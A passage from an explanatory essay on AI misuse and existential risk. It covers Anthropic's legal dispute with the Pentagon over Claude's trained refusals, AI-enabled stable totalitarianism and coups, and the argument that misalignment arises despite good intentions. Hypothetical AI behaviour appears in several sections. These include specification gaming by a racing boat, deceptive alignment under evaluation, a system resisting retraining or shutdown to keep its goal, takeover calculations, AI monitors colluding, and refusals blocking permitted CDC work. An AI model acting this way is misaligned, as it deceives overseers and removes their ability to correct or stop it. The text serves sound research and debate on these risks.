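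Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operational decisions and became hostile in the press. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception.

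#### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 26 March barred the agencies from implementing, applying or enforcing the government's measures while the case continued. Judge Rita Lin, who issued the order, wrote that the measures appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic, as Tillman reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*.

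In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin went further and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, which Lin found hard to reconcile with the accusation of hostility. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

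In the Washington case, however, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In their order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they also cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal.

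On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the statute made a difference. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applied here, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even without a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but considered only what the company did. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and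 make a military operation fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the Act covered a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

The courts relied on different kinds of restriction. Lin emphasised that the usage policy was only a contract, which the department could have broken without Anthropic knowing, while Katsas emphasised refusals trained into the model, which the department could not simply ignore. They also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit found that the exclusion was a response to Anthropic refusing a contract term and was unrelated to its advocacy.

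Both rulings can stand at once. Mondaq's account describes a permanent injunction against the designation that Lin struck down and the related measures, but the department may still exclude Claude from its own contracts under the other statute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

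The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays the interview, in which he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider list than the two exclusions in Lin's account of the negotiations.

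Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance of Americans would be a misuse of Claude. Lin ruled on how the government may treat a company that refuses to help, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on which suppliers the department may exclude. The rulings record both sides' reasons in unusual detail, but a win for either side would not settle whether such surveillance is misuse.

### Four tests for a state's use of AI

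The department's position suggests that a use is misuse if it is illegal. Laws are public, they apply to every supplier, and in a democracy voters can replace the people who make them. A company's managers have no comparable authority, so Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" was partly reasonable. But the state being judged also writes the law, and many existing rules date from a time when large-scale analysis was impractical. In his January essay, Amodei gives the example of a government that records conversations in public places. He thinks this would probably be constitutional in the United States, where people used to be protected because nobody could sort through so much material. AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings without any change in the law.

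Under another test, drawn from Anthropic's terms, a use is misuse if the developer forbids it. This test can cover a harmful use before legislators react, but the result depends on which company sold the model and what it agreed to that year. Anthropic's government policy allowed more than its commercial policy, so work forbidden to a commercial customer could be permitted to a government one. A developer's restrictions can also obstruct work that few people would call harmful. In 2025, some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were refused because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice or negligence. The test also doesn't cover a state that trains its own model, because no outside developer's terms apply.

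A test based on human rights does not depend on the supplier or on national law. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits both "arbitrary" and "unlawful" interference with privacy, so a government cannot comply just by passing a statute that authorizes the interference. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security. Governments and courts disagree about what is necessary. The test also covers the privacy of foreigners, whom Anthropic's red line left out. That red line protected Americans, and the usage policy allowed some intelligence work directed at foreigners.

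The remaining test is whether AI helps somebody gain or keep power that the people subject to it cannot check through elections, independent courts or a free press. This test is close to Amodei's category of misuse for seizing power. It is the most relevant of the four to existential risk, because an inescapable dystopia is by definition a regime that nobody can remove. It is also the hardest to apply early, because a database that police use to find terrorists may be properly supervised today but help a president cancel an election in ten years.

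The four hypothetical cases below show how far the tests can diverge. "Illegal" refers to the law of the country concerned.

| Case | Illegal? | Against the developer's terms? | Violates rights? | Illegitimate power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US agency buys commercial records and uses Claude to profile millions of Americans | Possibly not | Yes, under Anthropic's exclusion | Probably | Depends on oversight and on what the agency does with the profiles |
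| An authoritarian state tracks a minority with a model it trained itself | No, if its own law permits it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A police officer uses a licensed AI tool to follow a former partner | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | No |
| A citizen uses AI to disguise criticism from a state censor | Perhaps | Usually not | No | No |

Neither the law nor the developer's terms can settle whether a government is misusing AI, because the authoritarian state complies with both while doing what most people who worry about AI surveillance have in mind. A legal test may also count the citizen who evades the censor as misusing AI, even though the citizen harms nobody. A test based only on power would miss the police officer's conduct, which is plainly misuse but threatens one person and leaves the political system as it was.

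If misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose, the rights and power tests are the more useful guides, because they help to show whether a lawful practice does harm. They do not show whether the harm is intended. The authoritarian state's intent is clear enough, but the American agency's is harder to judge. Its officials might be looking for terrorists and expect the safeguards to protect everyone else. If they are wrong, they may have been reckless or mistaken, and the damage, however serious, would then not be misuse under this definition.

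#### Privacy loss without a culprit

People lose a good deal of privacy without anyone trying to harm them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy and Power* (2001) that Big Brother, the watching dictator of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is a misleading picture of what databases do. He preferred Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which an indifferent bureaucracy makes decisions about a man who cannot find out what it knows about him. For example, a weather app collects locations to sell advertising, a broker combines them with shopping records, and a landlord or an insurer buys the result, all for ordinary commercial reasons.

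Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk leads to the same conclusion as Solove's account. If one data broker closed on principle, its competitors would sell much the same records, and a person who deleted one app would still appear in the data from others. Better behaviour by any one company would change little, whereas a law limiting what all of them could collect might change a lot. This explains why the 2025 International AI Safety Report could treat privacy as a systemic risk while the MIT repository, which covers a different part of the same process, lists surveillance under malicious actors.

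Commercial data collection also makes misuse easier and faster. A government that decides to persecute its critics no longer has to build a network of informers first, because companies have already collected much of the data it needs, and AI can search it. The persecution would still be misuse, so the commercial collection adds nothing to *r* through this route. But measures that begin only when someone shows bad intent would come after most of the surveillance had already happened.

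## Whether AI-enabled social control could become permanent

A government could use AI to persecute millions of people without causing an existential catastrophe. As with Bostrom's ten-year Reich, its rule would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were impossible to undo. It would also have to cover all or nearly all of the world, since people elsewhere could otherwise still build a better future.

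Neither condition measures how bad a regime is for the people living under it. *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), opens by noting that the governments of Russia, Germany, China and other countries together killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones fell or softened, so by Bostrom's definition their crimes were not existential catastrophes. Caplan adds that these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A future regime could therefore be less bloody than Stalin's and last much longer.

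Permanent social control of this kind is usually called *stable totalitarianism*. An EA Forum overview uses the term for a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or even forever. *Lock-in* is a broader term. Under one definition in *What is lock-in*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel defines lock-in more narrowly, as a situation in which a single decision-making agency stands at the top of the world order, relies on AGI and has values that never change. Those values could be good or bad, so stable totalitarianism is only one kind of lock-in.

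A regime could be close to permanent only if its chance of ending in any given year were very small. If that chance is the same every year, *h*, the regime's chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is 1 per cent, the regime has even odds of lasting 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union existed. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, *h* has to be about 0.07 per cent.

The risks that different causes pose to a regime roughly add together. If a regime faced five causes of collapse, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of ending it in a given year, and AI removed four of them, the regime would still have only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. These numbers are invented, and real regimes don't face constant odds. But a ruler who wants permanence has to deal with nearly every cause of collapse, including ones nobody has thought of.

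### What ended earlier regimes

In a 2005 summary of his chapter for the economics website Econlib, Caplan found one consolation, that the major totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes this to outside competition, internal resistance and succession problems. Economic failure and disobedience by soldiers and officials also contributed. AI would affect each of these factors differently.

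A popular revolt usually requires discontented people to find one another and agree on a time and place. AI surveillance could interrupt both steps by searching private messages for likely organisers and identifying everyone who turns up to a first, small protest. It would work less well against a sudden riot over food prices, because nobody plans one. So AI could probably make organised revolt very rare without eliminating unrest. What happens to an angry crowd would still depend on whether security forces obeyed orders.

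Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might stop cooperating. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this dependence as a basic limit on power. Soldiers have often refused to cooperate. The Romanian army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, and he was dead within days. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow and failed, partly because troops would not storm the parliament building.

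Forethought argues that advanced AI would remove the limit, because a leader could replace those people with systems loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, armed forces under pressure from a rival buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. Such a leader could take power with less help than past coups needed, and Forethought notes that some of those needed only a few battalions. Afterwards the leader could also replace the allies who helped.

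This would be the most important change, because mass refusal has been the last protection against rulers whom nothing else could stop. Current technology is still far from making this change possible. Forethought says its scenarios depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could cut this to less than $1, but adds that matching humans at every task requires significant technical progress.

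Some regimes have softened after a change of leader, without being overthrown. Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In both cases the change came from inside the leadership, so better surveillance of the public would not have prevented it. Caplan therefore considers succession central to how long a totalitarian regime can last.

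Clare suggests that a regime could solve this problem by encoding its ideology and objectives in an AI system that outlives its founders. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the technical case. People forget or reinterpret goals, and they die, but a computer can store many copies of a detailed statement of goals and compare them to correct errors. AGI systems could then interpret the goals and act on them. The paper concludes that institutions built this way could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. It argues that this would be feasible but leaves open how likely anyone is to do it.

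A ruler who wanted to make AI-enabled control permanent would have to choose between an AI that obeys whoever is in charge and one that follows fixed goals whatever anyone orders. The first would let the next leader change course, as Deng did after Mao, while the second would take away the ruler's own power to correct it. Few dictators would readily give a machine the authority to overrule them, although one who was dying and distrusted his heirs might.

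Foreign armies ended some of the worst regimes quickly. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years before the Allies defeated them, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four before Vietnam drove them from power. Domestic surveillance doesn't protect a regime from invasion. AI could remove the threat of invasion only by giving one state, or a close alliance, decisive superiority over all the others. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress might give one country that superiority. A coup in that country could then lead to control of the rest of the world.

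Economic failure is harder to assess. The educated workers and open communication that make a country rich have traditionally also made it harder for dictators to control. An economy run mostly by AI would weaken this trade-off, because strikes would lose their force and a ruler could neglect the population without reducing economic output. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a related scenario in which human-level AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe outcome, and also considers it possible that AI brings abundance and unprecedented freedom. AI might not fix bad economic planning, but a world government without competitors could survive even if it were quite inefficient.

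### Evidence from China

The suppression of unrest is the best measured of these effects. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether face recognition helps Chinese authorities keep control. They searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. They then compared local purchases with protests, threats and public demands from 2014 to 2020, using GDELT, a database of events compiled from news reports.

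They first found that unrest led to purchases of police AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a large district below the level of a province) was one standard deviation higher, its purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Purchases rose mainly after the unrest, which suggests that officials were responding to it.

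It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places with more unrest bought more of it, so a simple comparison might have made face recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues used local weather to avoid this problem. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. The researchers could then test whether the same kind of weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI.

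A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. The main estimate is not very precise. In the baseline analysis it was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it met the usual, stricter 5 per cent level when the researchers allowed for differences in population.

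Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small real-world example of the substitution Forethought describes, but officers still ran the system, and people were still needed to make arrests.

The companies also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract following local unrest, a typical firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, many of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which AI quells dissent and spending on repression helps the AI industry innovate. If the cycle is strong, political control may not slow the economy as much as it did in the Soviet Union.

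None of this is close to evidence that such control would be permanent. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and the Communist Party had governed for more than sixty years before their data begin. They measured local unrest over a few years, and most of it never threatened the government, so a drop of a quarter in one cause of protest can't be converted into a drop in *h*. Their results also don't show whether generals would obey an order to fire, who would succeed the current leader, or what a foreign power might do.

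The data could also understate what AI can do now, because they end in 2020, before language models could summarise private messages on the scale that Schneier expects. A more recent paper, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), supports the general direction of the results but does not measure the effect again. It concludes that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of sustaining mass surveillance, extends its reach and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. It also concludes that AI does not create authoritarian practices, and that these practices are not confined to authoritarian states. This fits the Chinese results, in which AI made an existing police apparatus more effective. Neither study describes how these effects could lead to control of the world.

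### Reasons to doubt that control would last

People who expect even an AI-equipped dictatorship to fail often begin by arguing that dictators are poorly informed, because subordinates hide bad news from a ruler who punishes it and citizens hide their opinions. On 21 December 1989, Ceaușescu summoned a huge crowd in Bucharest to show that he still had support, and it jeered him on live television. An AI system that had read the crowd's private conversations might have warned him.

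AI surveillance could leave a ruler badly informed, because people who know that a machine reads their messages stop writing what they think, and the officials who run the machine have reasons to adjust its reports. Rulers sometimes tolerate public complaints to stay informed. Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese censors generally did not suppress news of local unrest, and other work arguing that such news helps the central government learn what local officials conceal. A regime that used AI to silence everyone would lose this source of information. This seems a strong reason to expect bad policy but a weaker reason to expect collapse, because a badly informed ruler with obedient robots and no foreign enemies could survive mistakes that brought down Ceaușescu.

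The continued existence of rival states is a more serious obstacle. 80,000 Hours says that a stable totalitarian regime would first have to dominate the world and then eliminate competition, resistance and internal change, and that no regime has come close. Clare considers global domination by a single totalitarian power unlikely. AI could make it more likely if one country gained a large lead, but states that fear being dominated have strong reasons to catch up, steal the technology or attack while they still can. Several dictatorships with AI could also divide the world between them, and exports of surveillance tools might help such regimes spread. That would be dreadful, but each regime would still have armed rivals, so none could be confident of lasting forever.

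Citizens can also use AI to resist control. A dissident can use it to translate banned books, get around a censor or investigate a corrupt official, and a citizens' group with a good model can do analysis that once needed a government department. How much this helps depends on access. Forethought is especially worried about a small group gaining exclusive use of the most capable systems, perhaps running millions of copies while everyone else has something much weaker. A state can also block services, seize computers and arrest people, which a dissident's software cannot do. Wide access before a takeover could protect freedom more than any tool citizens acquire afterwards, which is partly why Forethought recommends sharing capabilities among several independent institutions.

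Nobody has a good record of predicting politics over centuries, which is also a general reason for caution. Even a supporter of the lock-in argument has admitted that it is vulnerable. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists the idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years among the weakest parts of its author's own series, and describes his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

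Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can reply that history is a poor guide because the old sources of change (ageing leaders, unreliable soldiers, lost or reinterpreted texts) would no longer operate. This is a good answer for the causes they can name, but unknown causes are more of a problem. If these had only a 0.1 per cent chance of ending the regime each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but less than one chance in 10,000 of lasting ten thousand. Literal permanence requires the yearly chance of collapse to keep falling towards zero. Still, uncertainty about the distant future is no reason to count on the regime collapsing, and it could be an unacceptable risk even if it were not certain to last for ever.

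### Caplan's estimate

In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He acknowledges the "complexity and guesswork" behind the figure, which is his own judgement, informed by the history of a handful of regimes and not derived from a model.

Caplan's estimate of the probability drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He therefore thinks most of the risk comes from political unification, and warns that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could help bring about something worse.

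Spread evenly over the thousand years, Caplan's 5 per cent is a chance of about 0.5 per cent per century that such a regime begins, which is still about fifty times Ord's rough figure for natural existential risk. The comparison is rough, because humanity might recover after a regime that lasts a thousand years and then falls. Some of the outcomes in the 5 per cent would then be immense tragedies but not existential catastrophes.

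Caplan's estimate also covers every route to world totalitarianism, and it dates from long before today's AI. AI should raise it if AI makes a single dominant state much more likely or solves the problem of leadership succession. Yet 80,000 Hours, writing with AI in mind, puts the risk much lower than Caplan. There is too little evidence about global domination, or what would follow it, for either number to support a precise conclusion. They disagree mainly about whether one government could come to control everyone, and the Chinese evidence on face recognition has little bearing on that.

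### Why permanent rule needs obedient AI

A ruler who replaces soldiers, officials and heirs with AI depends on the AI instead of those people. It controls the weapons, analyzes the intelligence and runs the ministries. If it has aims of its own, it is in a better position to overthrow him than a general would be, and there may be nobody left who can stop it.

Forethought discusses how AI could enable a coup whether or not people learn to align AI systems. If they learn to, someone could align the systems with one person or a small group and use them to take power. If they fail to align them without realising it, a coup leader might rely on systems that only appear loyal, and the coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. Forethought thinks obviously misaligned systems would deter most plotters.

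In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that an attempted coup would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it in the meantime. The commenter adds that if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

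The worst form of social control, which needs no human cooperation and which no human resistance can defeat, requires that someone has already solved alignment in the narrow sense of making AI obey the ruler. The solution must also be very reliable. For the regime to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, the chance of a fatal failure of obedience would have to stay below 0.07 per cent a year, even if nothing else threatened the regime. Human soldiers usually defect one at a time or unit by unit, which gives a ruler some warning, but thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws and could all disobey him at once. He could have several different models monitor one another, but he would then have to trust them not to collude.

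Ordinary repression requires far less reliability than this. The Chinese police forces that Beraja and colleagues studied got results from software that makes mistakes, because officers could check its output. A dictatorship could use flawed AI alongside human enforcers for decades, imprisoning or killing a great many people, without handing control to a machine. So although unsolved alignment is an obstacle to permanent tyranny, it gives little protection against temporary tyranny.

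An alignment technique that makes AI reliably obedient therefore removes one of the main obstacles to permanent rule, unless something else limits whose orders the AI will follow. If the technique fails, a would-be world ruler could lose control of the AI and cause a different catastrophe. Neither case adds to *r*, because preventing misuse would have prevented both.

One kind of lock-in would add to *r*. Suppose the world's governments, frightened by a near-disaster, agree to set up an AI-run authority to keep the peace forever. They write its rules in good faith and make them impossible to amend, so that no future tyrant can corrupt them. If the rules contain a serious moral mistake that nobody in that generation can see, humanity might be unable to correct it, even though nobody misused the AI and it was always aligned with its founders' intentions.

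## The argument that good intentions do not prevent catastrophe

Suppose everyone with access to advanced AI wishes humanity well. No terrorist has a copy, no ruler wants to crush his opponents, and the people who run the AI companies would give up their power if they thought it would help. Nobody in this world misuses AI, so the remaining existential risk from AI is *r*.

People with good intentions could still make honest mistakes, start wars out of fear, or lock in moral errors. AI safety researchers mostly worry instead that someone well-meaning will build a very capable system with aims that nobody intended, and that by the time anyone notices, nobody will be able to stop it.

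The argument that work against misuse would not prevent this has four premises:

1. Developers who want no harm will deploy AI that is able to overpower human control.
2. Wanting a good outcome does not make an AI system pursue it.
3. A capable enough system with unintended aims could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Measures against misuse act on people with bad aims, so they do not reach this case.

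The conclusion is that ending misuse would not end the existential risk from AI.

The first three premises imply that *r* is above zero. The fourth is about policy, and rules out the possibility that measures against misuse would remove the remaining risk by accident. The premises refute the elimination reading if they can all be true together. The threshold reading depends on how likely that is, which is found by multiplying the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, with "could" in the third read as "would". Someone who gives each premise a one-in-ten chance gets 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's rough figure for natural risk over a century. Someone who gives each a one-in-two chance gets about 6 per cent.

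### How training can produce unintended aims

Premise 2 depends on the fact that developers of modern AI don't write a system's aims directly into it. They choose a way of scoring behaviour, and a training process repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise the score. The developers hope that the finished system scores well because it has the aim they intended, but training checks only the score. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) therefore describe misalignment as something that happens "despite good human intentions".

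Researchers call it *reward misspecification* when a score measures the wrong thing, and *specification gaming* when a system exploits the error. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor mention a famous example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay that is otherwise sceptical about catastrophic misalignment. An AI agent learning to race boats in a computer game scored points for hitting targets. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

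To use invented numbers, suppose each target is worth 10 points, the course has 20 of them, and finishing earns another 100 points and ends the game. A boat that hits every target and finishes gets 300 points. But three of the targets are close together and reappear after being hit, and a boat can circle all three every 10 seconds. In a five-minute game, it can make 30 circuits and collect 900 points. Training that favours higher scores will favour the circling boat, even though the designer wanted a race and nothing has malfunctioned.

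A finishing bonus of more than 700 points would fix this game, but the designer would have to know about the loop to work that out. A system that runs a business or does research has many more ways to score well than a boat on a short course.

Companies that train language models often use people's judgements as the score instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe it, people compare alternative answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. This improves on counting targets, because people recognise many bad answers that no designer thought to forbid. But it still rewards whatever the evaluators approve of, so if they can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, both earn the same score, and the wrong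 one may be easier to produce.

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system learns an aim that fits every training case but differs from the intended aim elsewhere. For example, a developer might train a robot to deliver parcels to reception desks in 1,000 office buildings. The robot earns a point only when the parcel reaches the desk, which is exactly what the developer wants. But every building has a blue sign above the desk, so a robot that heads for the sign would score 1,000, the same as one that heads for the desk, and the score gives no reason to prefer the second. If the robot has learned to head for the sign, and the developer sends it to a hospital where the blue sign hangs over the pharmacy, it will avoid trolleys and patients on the way but take the parcels to the pharmacy.

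A better score would not have helped here, because the pharmacy delivery would have counted as a failure under the existing score if it had come up in training. Training in more varied buildings would have helped only if the developer had thought of moving the sign. Something comparable happened with a real product, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it looked accurate in the company's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. The tool had no aims in any interesting sense, but it had learned to rely on a clue that was useless when doctors needed a warning.

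The equivalent of the hospital is hard to include in training for a very powerful system, because in every training case the developer can still inspect the system, correct it or switch it off. Throughout training, a system that aims to do what the developer wants might behave exactly like one that aims to please the developer only for as long as the developer can switch it off. The two would behave differently only once the system could escape correction, and no sensible developer would set up that situation for real. Researchers call the second case *deceptive alignment*, in which a system appears aligned under evaluation but behaves harmfully after gaining enough power.

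Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary caution would catch most dangerous faults. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important job. This argument works for the circling boat, whose fault is obvious to anyone watching. It is weaker for the parcel robot, which has a flawless record until the day it enters the hospital, and it gives little reassurance about a system that behaves well because people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. They may be right, but the protection would then come from solving that problem, and a developer's good intentions would help only by giving her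 a reason to try.

An aim can also go out of date. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change as people's goals change. Suppose a government trains a system to keep electricity cheap, and the training works. Ten years later, voters care more about clean air, but the system still pursues cheap electricity and so has become misaligned.

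### Why an unintended aim could be dangerous

A boat going in circles and a robot that leaves parcels in a pharmacy are not dangerous. Supporting premise 3 therefore requires a reason to think that a much more capable system would do something worse than fail at its job.

The usual reason is *instrumental convergence*, an idea that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung trace mainly to Bostrom and Omohundro, another early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. A painter and a property developer want different things, but both can use more money. Similarly, AI systems with very different final goals could all use more computers, energy and influence. They would also have reason to stay switched on and keep their present goals, because a system can't achieve its goal after someone has shut it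 down or given it a different one.

In the electricity example, the system's only goal is cheap electricity. If officials retrain it to care about clean air, electricity will cost more, so resisting them serves that goal, even though nobody gave the system the aim of resisting the government. If it could overpower the officials and everyone else who might interfere later, doing so would secure cheap electricity permanently. Even if the system hates no one, this could end in extinction or in people permanently losing control of their future, both of which are existential catastrophes.

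#### Sharadin's objection

Sharadin (2024), as summarised by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, doubts that extreme power is useful enough to be worth pursuing. Whether something promotes a goal depends on the alternatives, and for most goals an enormous amount of power is not much better than a moderate amount. A system may also get further by specialising in its task than by pursuing something as general as power, and trying to disempower humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits.

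Suppose a system with a modest budget has a 95 per cent chance of completing its task, and that control of the world would raise this to 99 per cent. Suppose also that a takeover attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that people would shut the system down if it failed. Attempting a takeover would then lower the chance of completing the task to about 89 per cent, so the system does better not to try.

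Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a takeover would be easy for a sufficiently superior system, so the drawbacks would be small. In the example, if the chance of failure is 1 per cent instead of 10, the system completes its task 98 per cent of the time by taking over, compared with 95 per cent if it doesn't. Taking over is the better option as long as the failure rate is below about 4 per cent. They also expect strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals. "Have fun tonight" is a closed-ended goal, because it is finished by the morning, while "maximize pleasure" has no limits in space or time. If control of the world let a system achieve a thousand times as much of whatever it pursued, a takeover would be worth attempting on average even if it failed 99 times out of 100.

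As for specialisation, they point out that a system that can take many actions at once could work directly on its task and also accumulate power. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important way to stay alive, but people also look after their health in less effective ways.

Sharadin's objection therefore seems strong for systems with limited abilities and limited goals, and much weaker for very capable systems with open-ended goals. Developers have some control over which kind they build, but the open-ended kind may well be more useful, so even a well-meaning developer could want to build it.

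#### Gallow's objection, and systems guided by habit

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set aside an objection by Gallow (2024) in a footnote because it mostly concerns one-off decisions, whereas they expect dangerous behaviour to arise over a sequence of decisions. They add that Gallow's brief discussion of sequences does not contradict instrumental convergence. The difference matters because a system that makes one choice and then stops has little use for spare computers or for staying switched on. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why they think the objection misses the important cases, but they do not answer it in full.

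Another objection is that advanced AI might not pursue a single coherent goal. Some forms of reinforcement learning teach a system which actions tend to earn a high score in which situations. The reward shapes these habits without becoming a goal that the system tries to maximise. The resulting system could be a collection of competing rules of thumb that each apply only in certain contexts. Much quick, intuitive human decision-making seems to work like this. A person with a habit of tidying their kitchen does not usually try to control every other kitchen, and an AI system made of habits might likewise not seek widespread control.

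Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that systems like this can still respond to incentives. They expect any system that deserves the name AGI to be able to plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve problems and a neural network can learn to plan internally even if its training method involves no explicit planning. A system that plans can work out that power is useful. If a system doesn't plan, its habits survived training because they were useful, so they might include habits of gaining power. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it safely, and that some of those people might want to out of habit rather than calculation.

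Proponents of this argument also cite a formal result that seeking power is optimal for most possible reward functions, or ways of scoring behaviour. This is less alarming than it sounds, since developers don't pick a reward function at random, and a trained system may not behave optimally for the one they picked. But it does suggest that something has to go right for a system to be harmless, and that people shouldn't assume it will.

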